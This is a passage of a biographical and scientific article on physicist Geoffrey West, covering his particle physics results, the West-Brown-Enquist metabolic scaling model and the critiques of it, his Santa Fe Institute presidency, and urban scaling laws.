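# Geoffrey West: from particle physics at Los Alamos to the science of scaling at the Santa Fe Institute

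## Cambridge, Stanford and particle physics at Los Alamos

Geoffrey West (born 15 December 1940 in Taunton, Somerset) is a British theoretical physicist. He spent the first half of his career studying the particles inside the atomic nucleus, then turned to the sizes of animals, cities and companies. He founded the particle theory group at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and from 2005 to 2009 he was president of the Santa Fe Institute, a private institute in the same state that studies complex systems.

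Scaling appears in both halves of West's career. A scaling law is a regular relation between the size of a system and one of its properties. It is usually a power law, Y = Y0 × N^b, where N is the size, Y the property, Y0 a constant, and b the exponent, which determines how fast Y grows with N. For example, doubling the side of a cube makes its surface area four times as large and its volume eight times as large, so as functions of the side they have exponents 2 and 3. If size is measured by volume instead, the exponent for surface area is 2/3, because 8^(2/3) = 4. An exponent below 1 is sublinear, meaning that the property grows more slowly than size, and the larger cube has half as much surface per unit of volume as the smaller one. If size is measured by surface area and volume is the property, the exponent is 3/2, which is superlinear, meaning above 1.

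### Training and posts

West went to Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, to study mathematics, but its abstraction frustrated him and he changed to physics. At first, physics did not suit him much better. According to *Geoffrey West*, an American Physical Society profile from his early sixties, he applied to Stanford as "really just a ruse to go to California" and planned to return to England after a year or two and become a writer. He arrived in 1961, the year of his Cambridge BA, in time to watch the construction of Stanford's linear accelerator, SLAC, as Symmetry's *The scale of things* recounts. He did unexpectedly well and stayed.

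West completed his doctorate in 1966 under the physicist Leonard Schiff. His thesis title, as listed in Academic Tree's *Geoffrey B. West, PhD*, covers two subjects: the form factors of three-body nuclei, and Coulomb scattering and the form factor of the pion. A form factor measures how charge is spread out inside a particle. Coulomb scattering is scattering by the electric force, and the pion is a light, short-lived particle that is subject to the strong nuclear force. Much of his best-known physics over the next ten years grew out of these subjects.

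According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (West, 2014), West next worked at Cornell from 1966 to 1968 and at Harvard from 1968 to 1970, with an overlapping fellowship at MIT, and was then an assistant professor at Stanford from 1970 to 1975.

Accounts of West's years at Los Alamos differ. His curriculum vitae lists him as founder and leader of the Elementary Particle Physics and Field Theory Group from 1975 to 1988, and as program manager for high energy physics from 1995 to 2001. Greenwood (2012) writes in *Geoffrey West Finds the Physical Laws Embedded in Human Cities* that he helped found the group in 1974. The biographical note to West's own article, *Scale and Dimension: From Animals to Quarks* (1984), also gives 1974 as the year he arrived, but it ends his leadership in 1981, when he became a Laboratory Fellow. Symmetry reports that he led the group for almost 30 years. The one-year difference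 at the start hardly matters, but the disagreement over how long he led the group is larger. "Almost 30 years" looks like his whole stay at the laboratory, which he left for the Santa Fe Institute in 2003. It is harder to choose between 1981 and 1988, though the earlier date comes from the laboratory's own magazine, at a time when he worked there.

West's group at Los Alamos worked on what became the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and the forces between them, except gravity. West told Greenwood that they simulated the theory numerically because the laboratory had such large computers, while physicists elsewhere worked with pen and paper. Los Alamos is best known for nuclear weapons, but West's programs had nothing to do with them, as the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in The New York Review of Books.

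### Bjorken scaling

In particle physics, "scaling" had its own meaning, which came from the experiments at SLAC. An electron fired at a proton exchanges a photon with it. Two quantities describe the collision: ν, the energy the electron gives up, and Q², the square of the momentum it transfers (in the relativistic sense, which also accounts for energy). A larger Q² gives finer resolution. If the proton survives whole, Q² = 2Mν, where M is the proton's mass, and a form factor that depends only on Q² describes how far the scattering falls short of scattering from a point charge. If the proton breaks up, Q² and ν can vary independently, so the structure functions that describe the proton's response could depend on both.

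Experiments at SLAC in the late 1960s showed that, to a good approximation, the structure functions depend only on the ratio x = Q²/(2Mν), as the theorist James Bjorken had proposed. If Q² and ν both double, the structure functions stay the same. Because of this property, called Bjorken scaling, measurements of a structure function at many energies and angles, which might have needed a surface to represent them, fall on a single curve, which need not be a power law.

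This result bears on quarks because constituents with a radius of their own would introduce a length into the problem, and the proton's response would change once the photon's resolution became fine enough to probe inside them. No such change appeared, so the electrons were striking things with no detectable size. In the parton model, which treats a fast proton as a stream of such point-like constituents, x is the fraction of the proton's momentum that the struck constituent carries. The prediction that the structure function F2 depends on x and not on Q² is still the textbook starting point, for instance in *Multiplicity Distribution in the Color Glass Condensate Formalism* (2026). West joined the Stanford faculty during this period, and in 1971 he published a theorem that he offered as evidence that the proton is composite.

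### The West-Yennie phase

His most durable early result concerns protons that scatter off each other at small angles. They interact through both the strong nuclear force and electric repulsion. Each interaction has a quantum amplitude, which is a complex number, and the scattering rate is the squared magnitude of their sum. The electric amplitude grows as 1/|t| as the momentum transfer |t| goes to zero, so electric repulsion dominates at the smallest angles and the strong force dominates at larger ones. In a narrow range between, the two amplitudes are comparable and interfere.

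Physicists use that interference to measure ρ, the ratio of the real to the imaginary part of the strong amplitude in the forward direction. The strong scattering rate alone depends on ρ², which does not show the sign of ρ. The interference term gives both sign and size, as *Odderon Exchange in Elastic Proton-Proton and Proton-Antiproton Scattering at TeV Energies* (2025) explains. Extracting ρ requires knowing the relative phase of the two amplitudes, which cannot simply be added because the electric force has a long range and also acts before and after the nuclear collision.

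West and Donald Yennie worked out this phase in 1968. The total amplitude is F_N + e^(iαφ) F_C, where F_N is the strong part, F_C is the electric part and α ≈ 1/137 is the strength of electromagnetism. Their result for two protons, in its usual approximate form, is φ = −[ln(B|t|/2) + γ], where B is the rate at which strong scattering falls off with |t| and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The sign is reversed for a proton and an antiproton.

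*A complex logistic equation for universal energy evolution in hadronic elastic scattering* (2025) still uses the formula to join the electric amplitude to a new model of the strong one. Robert Cahn offered an alternative in 1982, treating the same interference in the eikonal formalism, which adds up the effect of the force along a nearly straight path. *Elastic proton-proton and pion-proton scattering in holographic QCD* (2026) uses an eikonal phase of this kind instead of the West-Yennie one. This phase has the same logarithm and the same γ, plus a correction that depends on a parameter of the particles' charge distribution. Cahn's treatment has not settled the question, and *Models for differential cross section in proton-proton scattering* (2025) still lists the Coulomb phase among its limitations.

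### The Drell-Yan-West relation

In 1970 West, and independently Sidney Drell and Tung-Mow Yan, connected the two kinds of electron scattering. If the proton's elastic form factor falls as (1/Q²)^n at large Q², then its structure function falls as (1−x)^(2n−1) as x approaches 1. For the proton, n = 2, so the form factor falls as 1/Q⁴ and the structure function as (1−x)³.

The two measurements, one of protons that survive and one of protons that shatter, are linked because a proton can survive a violent blow only if all its quarks end up travelling together in the new direction. This is easiest when the struck quark already carried nearly all the momentum and the others had so little that they could readily follow. In such protons x is close to 1, and experiments can measure directly how common they are by inelastic scattering.

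The exponents can be checked with a short calculation that Capelo-Astudillo, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) carry out for a present-day model of the proton in *Proton generalized parton distributions from electromagnetic form factors*. Here y = 1−x is the share of momentum that the struck quark does not carry (unrelated to the y in the next section). Near y = 0, the distribution of quarks is proportional to y^b. Each value of y contributes to the elastic form factor with a weight exp(−aQ²y²), where a is a constant, so only values up to roughly 1/Q contribute significantly. The integral of y^b from 0 to 1/Q is proportional to (1/Q)^(b+1), or (1/Q²)^((b+1)/2). Matching this to a form factor that falls as (1/Q²)^n gives b = 2n−1. With b = 3, the form factor falls as 1/Q⁴.

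Capelo-Astudillo and colleagues take b = 3.10 for the proton's up quarks and 3.18 for its down quark, which gives n values of 2.05 and 2.09. They warn that a good fit over a limited range of Q² does not prove that the experiments have reached the region where the limiting powers hold, a warning that also applies to the original relation.

The relation has done worse outside the proton. It concerned targets with spin 1/2, and the pion has spin 0. A pion has two valence constituents, so n = 1 and the rule would give (1−x)^1. *Insights into the Emergence of Mass* (2021) puts the exponent at 2 at the scale where the pion looks like two dressed quarks, and above 2 at the scales that experiments reach. It notes that physicists have long known that the original form fails for the pion. *Pion parton distribution function in light-front holographic QCD* concludes only that an exponent of 2 cannot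 be excluded. In *Quark Counting, Drell-Yan West, and the Pion Wave Function*, Alberg and Miller (2024) also find that the original rule fails, provided that a power law describes the pion's wave function or that the high-x region matters for the form factor. They propose a modified relation.

A formula also named after the three physicists expresses a form factor as the overlap of two wave functions, one before the particle is struck and one after. *Covariant analysis of electromagnetic current on the light cone* (2025) calls the formula celebrated but examines a difficulty with it. The formula assumes a particular frame of reference, and even in that frame a contribution from the creation and annihilation of particle pairs may not vanish as it should.

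### y-scaling in nuclei

West's third result applies the reasoning behind x to protons and neutrons in a nucleus instead of quarks in a proton. Nobody can build a target of free neutrons, so experimenters used deuterium, whose nucleus is one proton and one neutron. The neutron's motion blurred the data, and West published corrections for this in 1972 and 1973. His 1975 review, "Electron Scattering from Atoms, Nuclei and Nucleons", treated the motion of protons and neutrons as something to measure rather than correct for.

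When an electron delivers energy ν and momentum q to a nucleon of mass M already moving with momentum k, the nucleon's kinetic energy rises from k²/2M to (k+q)²/2M, ignoring binding and relativity. If y is the component of k along q, energy conservation gives ν = q²/2M + qy/M, so y = Mν/q − q/2, which can be calculated from measurements of the electron alone. A nucleon that was at rest has y = 0, and any struck nucleon had a momentum of at least |y|, which is why *Meson-exchange currents and nuclear correlations in neutrino and electron scattering with nuclei* (2026) defines y as the minimum momentum of the struck nucleon. If the measured rate is divided by the rate for a single nucleon and plotted against y, data taken at different values of q should fall on one curve, f(y), which gives information about how fast nucleons move inside the nucleus.

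The division is only approximate because a nucleon can collide with others on its way out of the nucleus. West was still working on that complication in 1991, with Emanuele Pace and Giovanni Salmè.

The idea has found wide new use under the name superscaling. *Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering Cross Sections at Medium Energies* (2025) distinguishes two properties. In scaling of the first kind, the curve does not depend on q once q exceeds about 400 to 500 MeV/c. In scaling of the second kind, the same curve fits different nuclei. Superscaling combines the two. It replaces y with a dimensionless variable, but the function it defines is close to the old f(y), apart from a factor. Neutrino physicists now use it too, because they detect neutrinos through collisions with nuclei and need a reliable nuclear model. The *NuSTEC Review* (2026) treats scaling analyses as a test that such a model should pass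 before anyone applies it to electron or neutrino data. Of the three results, this one seems to have aged best, at least judging by how much current work depends on it.

### The renormalization group

Bjorken scaling was puzzling because quarks behaved in these collisions as if they were nearly free, although the force between them is so strong that no one has ever isolated one. Physicists explained this with the renormalization group, a method for finding how a theory changes with the scale at which one looks at it. West described the method in 1984 as an extension of ordinary dimensional analysis. Calculations in quantum field theory give infinite answers, and the procedure that removes the infinities, renormalization, introduces an arbitrary reference scale μ. Physical predictions cannot depend on the choice of μ, and this requirement alone makes the strength of a force, g, depend on the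 energy of the process. Even the 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism is its value at one particular scale. For weak coupling the rule is dg/d(ln μ) = −bg³, where b is a constant that one can calculate for each theory. Its solution is 1/g² = 1/g0² + 2b ln(μ/μ0), where g0 is the strength at the scale μ0. The force grows stronger at high energy in electromagnetism, where b is negative, but weakens in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, where b is positive. David Politzer and, independently, David Gross and Frank Wilczek discovered this weakening, called asymptotic freedom, in 1973. It explains why the quarks seemed nearly free. It also explains why Bjorken scaling is a good approximation but not exact, since the structure functions change with Q² only logarithmically, as QCD predicts.

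Much of West's later particle physics was an attempt to understand QCD where the force is strong and this approximation breaks down. One subject was the glueball, a particle made of gluons, the carriers of the strong force, with no quarks in it. In 1987 he and his Los Alamos colleague Stuart Raby also proposed a new heavy particle, the magnino, to explain both the unseen mass of galaxies and the Sun's apparent shortage of neutrinos. The shortage no longer needs the magnino to explain it, because experiments around 2001 showed that the missing neutrinos had changed type on the way to Earth. West worked on glueballs for longer, and published a theorem about the lightest of them in 1996, three years after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), the Texas accelerator that American particle physicists had been counting on. In April 1997 he was lecturing on glueballs at Yale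 and SLAC and on the heart and lungs at Brown and Brandeis.

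## The move to biology and the theory of metabolic rate

The lectures on the heart and lungs presented a theory that West had just published in Science with James Brown, an ecologist at the University of New Mexico, and Brown's student Brian Enquist. Biologists had known for 65 years that large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones, by a fairly predictable amount. The three men traced the size of this difference to how blood vessels branch.

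### West's account and the record

West traces his move to biology to Congress's cancellation of the SSC in October 1993. Afterward, he kept hearing that physics had been the science of the twentieth century and that biology would be the science of the twenty-first. He told the American Physical Society that this was "so manifestly stupid" that anger helped start him thinking about biology, but in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018) he attributed his reaction to ignorance and maybe arrogance. Biology seemed to him to lack the quantitative principles of physics, so he decided to look for some. He chose to work on aging partly because he was in his fifties and came, as he told Radio Cafe, from "a short-lived line of men". He wanted to calculate why people live for about 100 years and not for ten or a billion. In the process, he says, he learned "to my amazement" that metabolic rate, the energy an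 animal uses per unit of time, follows a power law.

In his 1984 article for the Los Alamos magazine, nine years before the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, West plotted the metabolic rates of mammals against their weights. He noted that the slope was close to 3/4, although an argument from surface area predicts 2/3, and concluded that something besides simple geometry was at work. He wrote that it was not his purpose to discuss why, and moved on to other examples of scaling, including birds' eggs, roast turkeys and rowing boats.

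West stayed interested in scaling. His curriculum vitae lists a talk on scaling "from Animals to Quarks" in April 1989, and one on size and fractals in biological and physical systems in June 1993, four months before the SSC was cancelled. It also lists talks on the science and politics of the SSC at four universities in 1990 and 1991, so he had reason to take the cancellation hard. Aging first appears in the list in January 1995, with "Towards a Theory of Longevity and Death". This evidence suggests that the cancellation turned an old sideline into his main research, and his interest in aging may well date from then. His amazement in the 1990s may have been at how many other biological quantities scale with exponents that are multiples of 1/4, which his 1984 discussion of metabolic rate did not mention.

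West joined the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute in 1993. In the mid-1990s, Mike Simmons, a physicist who helped run the institute, introduced him to Brown and Enquist, and the three then met there for most of a day each week. Brown knew the ecology and the data on body size, and Enquist worked on plants, which also have branching supply systems. The two biologists already suspected that such networks explained how metabolic rate scales with body size, but they needed someone who could do the mathematics. West could do it, and he also had a physicist's habit of starting from an idealized average animal.

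The habit was not always well received. West told Physics Today that one referee found the claims of a later, much-cited paper convincing but thought such work had no place in biology. After one of his talks, a listener who studied crayfish asked what the theory could tell him about crayfish.

### Kleiber's law

The older expectation of a 2/3 exponent came from reasoning about heat loss. In 1883 the physiologist Max Rubner found that dogs of different sizes produce about the same amount of energy per square metre of body surface, as Ribeiro and Pereira (2021) recount in *A Gentle Introduction to Scaling Laws in Biological Systems*. Since surface area grows as mass to the power 2/3, metabolic rate should too. In 1932 Max Kleiber compared 13 species, from dove to steer, and got an exponent of 0.74, which biologists have since rounded to 3/4. The usual formula for mammals is about 70 × M^(3/4)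 kilocalories a day, with M in kilograms, or about 1,700 for a 70 kg person.

The two exponents are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of sizes. Over a millionfold range of mass, however, an exponent of 2/3 gives a 10,000-fold increase in metabolic rate, while 3/4 gives an increase of about 32,000-fold.

Under Kleiber's law, an animal twice as heavy as another needs 68 percent more energy (2^(3/4) = 1.68), or 16 percent less per kilogram. Popular accounts often get this wrong, and West has too. He told Radio Cafe that an animal of double the size needs only "75% as much" energy, which would be less than the smaller one needs. When the interviewer restated this as 1.75 times more for a 200-pound person than for a 100-pound one, West agreed that it was roughly right. A 75 percent increase with each doubling would require an exponent of 0.81. The mistake seems to come from reading the exponent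 as a percentage. The interviewer's example also compares two people, whereas Kleiber's law compares species, and biologists disagree about whether it holds within a species.

### The WBE model

The 1997 theory, known as the WBE model after its authors' initials, makes three assumptions about the network that supplies a body. The network is space-filling, meaning it reaches every part of the body. Its end units, which in mammals are the capillaries, are the same size in every species. And natural selection has shaped it to lose as little energy as possible.

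Under the second assumption, all capillaries are alike, so each delivers the same amount of oxygen and metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries, N_c. The remaining task is to derive how N_c grows with body mass. Suppose that every vessel divides into n smaller ones and that there are K levels of branching between the aorta and the capillaries. Then N_c = n^K.

The lengths of the vessels follow from space-filling. A vessel of length l and its downstream branches serve a volume of tissue of about l³. The vessels at each level must together serve the whole body, and each level has n times as many vessels as the one above, so l³ must shrink by a factor of n. Vessels at each level are therefore n^(−1/3) times as long as those at the level above, or about 0.79 times as long if each vessel divides in two.

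The energy assumption determines the radii. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries. At a junction, part of the wave bounces back and wastes energy unless the branches together oppose it as much as the parent vessel does. In large arteries, this requires the branches to have the same total cross-sectional area as the parent. Area is proportional to the square of the radius, so when a vessel divides into n equal branches, each branch has n^(−1/2) times the parent's radius, or about 0.71 times for two branches.

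The volume of a vessel is proportional to its length times the square of its radius, so it changes by a factor of n^(−1/3) × n^(−1) = n^(−4/3) per level. The aorta is K levels above the capillaries, so its volume is n^(4K/3) = N_c^(4/3) times that of one capillary. Each level holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the level below it, so the largest vessels dominate the total, and total blood volume also grows as N_c^(4/3). The three authors derived from the energy assumption that blood volume is proportional to body mass, M, and measurements agree. M therefore grows as N_c^(4/3), so N_c, and with it metabolic rate, grows as M^(3/4).

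In small vessels, friction damps the pulse, and the network loses least energy if radii shrink by only n^(−1/3) per level. Total area then increases from level to level and the blood slows down, which gives oxygen time to pass into the tissue. If the whole network were like this, every level would hold the same volume of blood and metabolic rate would be almost proportional to mass. The model still gives 3/4 because it has the same number of these narrow levels in every mammal, about 24 if vessels divide in two, and all the extra levels in a larger animal are wide. A human has about 34 levels in all. At a body mass of about one gram, no artery would be wide enough to carry a pulse, and the smallest mammals, the shrews, are not much heavier than that.

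The model also predicts many other exponents, which Ribeiro and Pereira list beside the measured ones. Its exponent for heart rate, −0.25, matches the measured value. It predicts 0.375 for the radius of the aorta, close to the measured 0.36. It does worse on the radius of the air sacs in the lung, predicting 0.083 against a measured 0.13. The list has no measured value for the number of capillaries, on which the whole derivation depends.

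In *The Fourth Dimension of Life* (1999), West, Brown and Enquist offered a more general argument that does not depend on networks of tubes, which are visible in mammals but not in single cells. They proposed that natural selection makes the internal surfaces through which an organism takes up resources as large as possible while keeping the distances inside it short. A surface folded tightly enough to fill a volume grows like a volume, as length cubed. The material it serves is that surface times a length, so it grows as length to the fourth power. The exponent relating surface to material is therefore 3/4 again, and in d dimensions it would be d/(d+1). The argument has to assume that selection pushes the folding all the way to the limit.

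### Whether the exponent is 3/4

In 1982 Alfred Heusner argued that the exponent for mammals was 2/3, but persuaded few people. Peter Dodds and colleagues reopened the question in 2001, and in 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour reanalyzed the mammal data and also concluded that it was 2/3. The case for 2/3 was strongest for animals under 10 kg. West and Brown replied in *Life's Universal Scaling Laws* (2004) that small species dominate such datasets. With Van Savage and others, they had assembled a larger dataset and weighted all body sizes equally, and their best fit was 0.74. But they confirmed that the exponent is lower among small mammals.

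West and Brown (2005) made a better argument, based on heart output. The blood a heart pumps per minute is its rate times the volume of each beat. Heart rate scales as M^(−1/4) and volume per beat as M, so output scales as M^(3/4). If metabolic rate scaled only as M^(2/3), the larger an animal was, the more its heart would pump beyond what its tissues used, and defenders of 2/3 would have to explain why. The 95 percent confidence interval for the heart-rate exponent is about −0.22 to −0.28, which excludes −1/3.

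In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues proposed that neither side was right. They found that the data for mammals, plotted on logarithmic axes, curve upward rather than forming a straight line. The exponent therefore rises with body size, so a researcher who studies mostly small animals will get something near 2/3, while one who includes more large animals will get 3/4. This explains much of the earlier disagreement. It also means that 3/4 is a fair average for mammals as a whole but describes the small ones poorly.

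The claim that 3/4 applies to all life has held up less well. A 2007 analysis of 127 published exponents, quoted in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), found "no universal metabolic allometry", meaning no single relation between metabolic rate and mass. According to Ribeiro and Pereira, 2/3 fits fish and crustaceans, while the exponent is about 1 for protists (single-celled organisms such as amoebae) and above 1 for bacteria. The 1999 argument was specifically intended to cover single-celled organisms.

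### Whether the derivation works

Jan Kozłowski and Marek Konarzewski argued in 2004 that the theory's assumptions contradict each other. If capillaries are all the same size and fill the body, their number should be proportional to body mass. Blood volume would then grow as M^(4/3), and in a large enough animal it would exceed the volume of the body. Brown, West and Enquist answered in 2005 that only the capillary itself has a fixed size, while the volume of tissue it serves grows as M^(1/4), as they had stated in 1997. This removes the contradiction, but it also implies that cells in large animals run slowly because each capillary serves more tissue.

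Kozłowski and Konarzewski also asked how a supply network could limit animals at rest, when the same network supplies four or five times as much during activity. West and Brown replied that the network determines how animals of different sizes compare when they are in the same state, rather than capping the rate of any one animal. But the exponent seems to depend on the state, since it is about 0.88 for maximum exertion, although that figure is disputed. *The Scaling of Maximum and Basal Metabolic Rates of Mammals and Birds* argues that 3/4 does not follow consistently from the original assumptions, and reformulates the model so that one network, adapting to demand, gives both exponents.

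Dodds and colleagues had also redone the calculation for pulsing blood and failed to get the 3/4 exponent. West and Brown objected that the calculation minimized the wrong quantity and left out the energy lost to reflected waves. Their objection looks sound, since the absence of reflections keeps total area constant in the large arteries.

The most damaging analysis came from researchers who liked the general approach, including one of West's collaborators. In *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) listed eight assumptions behind the model and calculated its predictions for animals of real size. Blood volume has two parts, one that grows as N_c^(4/3) and one that grows as N_c, where N_c is the number of capillaries. The first part makes the second negligible only in an infinitely large animal. In a small mammal, the narrow vessels hold a larger share of the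 blood, and the exponent is closer to 1. For mammals from shrew to whale, a straight line through the model's predictions has a slope of 0.81.

An average exponent of 0.81 where the data give 0.74 might be tolerable in so simple a model, but the curvature is harder to excuse, because the model's exponent falls toward 3/4 as animals get bigger, whereas the exponent in the data rises. The original authors have not been consistent on this point. The 1997 paper predicts exponents slightly above 3/4 for the smallest mammals. In their 2005 review, West and Brown predict exponents below 3/4, arguing that small mammals waste more energy on circulation and so need higher metabolic rates, and they count the low measured values as a success for the theory. Yet in the same review they say that metabolic rate becomes proportional to mass once arteries are too narrow for a pulse, which implies an exponent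 approaching 1. The calculation by Savage and colleagues supports the 1997 version. They conclude that many critics misunderstood the model, that supply networks remain a good way to think about the problem, and that this particular model needs amending.

### Rival explanations and the state of the dispute

Some rival theories also rely on a network but make fewer assumptions about its structure. In 1999, Jayanth Banavar and colleagues showed that the 3/4 exponent can arise in a much wider class of networks, without fractal branching. West and Brown objected that supplies in these networks pass from one cell to the next, which is not how most real circulatory systems work.

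Other rival theories start from the demand for energy. Charles-Antoine Darveau and colleagues proposed in 2002 that metabolic rate is the sum of many processes in the body, each with its own exponent. West and Brown found an inconsistency in the units of the group's formula, and pointed out that the separate exponents were inputs that the model did not explain.

An experiment with cells bears on this disagreement. Inside the body, cells from large mammals use less energy than cells from small ones. Ribeiro and Pereira describe a study in which cells from ten mammals all had the same metabolic rate when grown in culture, as one would expect if the network had been limiting the metabolic rate of the larger animals' cells. The other side answers that cells in a dish are not doing their normal work, so the comparison may reveal little about how much energy they need in the body.

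A third group combines two exponents. *A common origin for 3/4- and 2/3-power rules in metabolic scaling* (2015) derives both from one model and does not attribute the 2/3 to surface area. Fernando Ballesteros and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the energy an animal turns into useful work grows in proportion to mass, while the energy it gives off as heat grows as M^(2/3). The sum of these terms has an exponent that rises with size, so this theory at least predicts curvature in the right direction.

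The derivation was still under revision in 2026. *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law* (2026) keeps a space-filling network with identical end units but assumes that blood makes up a constant fraction of the body, which the 1997 paper had derived from the energy assumption. It also gives a theorem for networks that branch in other ways. The steps above give a metabolic exponent of 1/(2/a + 1/3) in three dimensions if radii change by a factor of n^(−1/a) per level. This is 3/4 when a = 2, the case of constant total area, but 0.88 when a = 2.5 and 1 when a = 3, so quite small departures from constant area would move the exponent away from 3/4.

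Despite this, the paper is still well regarded at the Santa Fe Institute. The institute's press reprinted it among the foundational papers of complexity science. Marquet, who is affiliated with the institute, calls it a "brilliant example" in *Quarter-Power Allometric Scaling and Life Dynamics*, his introduction to the reprint. Outside the institute, the idea that supply networks constrain metabolism has lasted better than the specific model, and no derivation of the exponent is generally accepted.

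### Growth, temperature and ecology

Between 2001 and 2004 West, Brown, Enquist and a widening group of colleagues extended the theory to growth, temperature and ecology. They modelled growth by dividing an animal's energy between maintaining its existing cells and making new ones, which gives dm/dt = a·m^(3/4) − b·m for a body of mass m, where a and b depend on the properties of cells. As the animal grows, its energy supply increases more slowly than the energy it needs for maintenance, so growth stops when m = (a/b)^4. After rescaling, data for 13 animals from shrimp to cow fall close to a single curve. They accounted for temperature by multiplying M^(3/4) by e^(−E/kT), which describes how chemical reactions speed up with warmth. Here T is absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is about 0.65 electronvolts, so an organism at 20°C should run about two and a half times as fast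 as one of the same size at 10°C. In 2004 Brown, West and three others combined size and temperature in what they called a metabolic theory of ecology, intended to predict population growth rates, population density and the energy use of whole ecosystems from the metabolism of individuals. In this theory, population density falls as M^(−3/4) while each individual's energy use rises as M^(3/4), so a population of large animals should use about as much energy per hectare as a population of small ones. West later adapted the growth equation to cities, where some of the exponents are greater than 1.

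## The Santa Fe Institute presidency and the theory of cities

West was working on cities before he became president of the Santa Fe Institute. His curriculum vitae lists a talk in Venice in November 2002, "Scaling in Social Organisations", which he gave while still at Los Alamos. He moved to the institute as a distinguished professor in 2003, became president in 2005, and published his main paper on cities in 2007, about halfway through his term.

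### President of the institute

Sources disagree by a year about when West was president of the Santa Fe Institute. His curriculum vitae gives 2005 to 2009, and a biography for the InterPlanetary Festival gives July 2005 through July 2009. The institute's *Geoffrey West awarded Los Alamos Medal* (2018) gives 2004 to 2008, but that end date must be wrong, because the agenda for the institute's *Science Board Symposium April 09* (2009) still lists him as president. The later dates also fit those of his predecessor and successor. His predecessor, the physicist Robert Eisenstein, took office in June 2003, according to Physics Today. The institute announced that his successor, the archaeologist Jeremy Sabloff, would take over on August 1, and Newswise's *David Krakauer selected as the Santa Fe Institute's next president* confirms that the year was 2009.

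In a message for the winter 2006 bulletin of the Santa Fe Institute, West wrote that finding brilliant people and persuading them to come was perhaps a president's most important task. He admired the formula of Max Perutz, who had run a Cambridge laboratory that produced 12 Nobel laureates: "No politics, no reports, no referees", only gifted people chosen by a few men of good judgment. West added that his institute could also depend on a few women of good judgment. The clearest change to appointments under him was in the postdoctoral program, which a gift turned into the Omidyar Fellowships. West expected the change to make the program more professional and more visible.

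The same message raised the question of how far social organizations are an extension of biology, which was also behind West's own work on cities. The agenda of the Santa Fe Institute's *2008 Annual Science Board Meeting* (2008) includes new initiatives on financial risk and the study of history. By January 2009, West was also promoting work on conflict and law. Other researchers led several of these projects, so it is hard to say how much of the direction was his.

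West spent much of his last year as president dealing with money problems. He told Grant, in *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times*, that about two thirds of the institute's funding came from private sources, and many of the donors depended on the financial markets. In autumn 2008 the institute froze salaries, postponed renovations and renegotiated visitors' fees, and West hoped that no further cuts would be necessary. But some donors delayed their year-end gifts, and in a January interview with the Santa Fe Institute (2009) he said that there would be a second cut of 10 percent. The budget was about $11.5 million, but funders had committed roughly half of it to specific projects. West estimated that the cuts would reduce the discretionary part by more than 25 percent and scientific activity by less than 5 percent. The financial trouble continued, and Sabloff reduced salaries in August 2010,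 as the Santa Fe Institute (2011) reported.

### Scaling in cities

West wrote the 2007 paper *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* with Luís Bettencourt of Los Alamos, José Lobo of Arizona State University, and Dirk Helbing and Christian Kühnert of the Dresden University of Technology. He helped design the research and write the paper, while the other four analyzed the data. The five asked whether large cities are scaled-up versions of small ones, much as an elephant is roughly a scaled-up mouse.

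For each quantity, they took the cities of one country or region, plotted the logarithm of the quantity against the logarithm of population, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the exponent b. In the United States and Europe, they defined a city as a labor market, meaning an urban core plus the surrounding districts that send it many commuters. In China they used administrative units. These are some of their results:

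| Quantity | Exponent | 95% range | Cities | Place and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 | 331 | US, 2001 |
| New AIDS cases | 1.23 | 1.18–1.29 | 93 | US, 2002–2003 |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 | 287 | US, 2003 |
| GDP | 1.15 | 1.06–1.23 | 295 | China, 2002 |
| GDP | 1.26 | 1.09–1.46 | 196 | EU, 1999–2003 |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 | 361 | US, 2002 |
| Household water use | 1.01 | 0.89–1.11 | 295 | China, 2002 |
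| Total housing | 1.00 | 0.99–1.01 | 316 | US, 1990 |
| Length of electrical cables | 0.87 | 0.82–0.92 | 380 | Germany, 2002 |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 0.74–0.92 | 29 | Germany, 2002 |
| Gasoline stations | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 | 318 | US, 2001 |

The authors sorted the exponents into three groups: superlinear for products of social life, good or bad; linear for individual needs such as housing; and sublinear for infrastructure. The evidence for infrastructure was the thinnest, with only four measures from two countries, and two of those measures concern gasoline.

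Unlike the WBE model, the paper does not derive its exponents, and the authors write that cities have no simple equivalent of biology's multiples of 1/4. Cities also do not seem to have the efficient networks of the WBE model. The energy that electrical cables lose as heat grows with an exponent of 1.11, which the authors take to mean that the supply network is not optimal.

West and his colleagues predicted that life speeds up in larger cities, whereas hearts beat more slowly in larger animals. The pace of life should grow as N^(b−1), where N is a city's population and b is the scaling exponent for social activity. Walking speeds in cities around the world do rise with population, but with an exponent of 0.09 ± 0.02, smaller than the 0.15 expected from a typical b of 1.15.

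With b = 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2^1.15 = 2.22 times as much, or 11 percent more per head. With b = 0.85, it needs 2^0.85 = 1.80 times as much infrastructure, or 10 percent less per head. The popular figure of 15 percent comes from the same misreading of the exponent as with Kleiber's law. Ribeiro and Netto (2024) point out in *Urban Scaling Laws* that this reading works only for small changes, as when 1 percent more people means about 1.15 percent more output. For output per head to rise by 15 percent, a city would have to be about two and a half times as large. According to the 2018 notice from the Santa Fe Institute, a city needs only about 85 percent as many roads as one half its size. This is a larger error, because it would mean fewer roads in total, when the law predicts 80 percent more.

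Researchers could also use the exponents to compare cities more fairly. Ranking cities by income per head favors large ones, because income per head tends to rise with city size. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), Bettencourt, Lobo, West and colleagues measured how far each city was above or below the value expected for its size. This method requires only that the scaling line describe existing cities well, so it does not depend on the growth argument.

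### The growth equation

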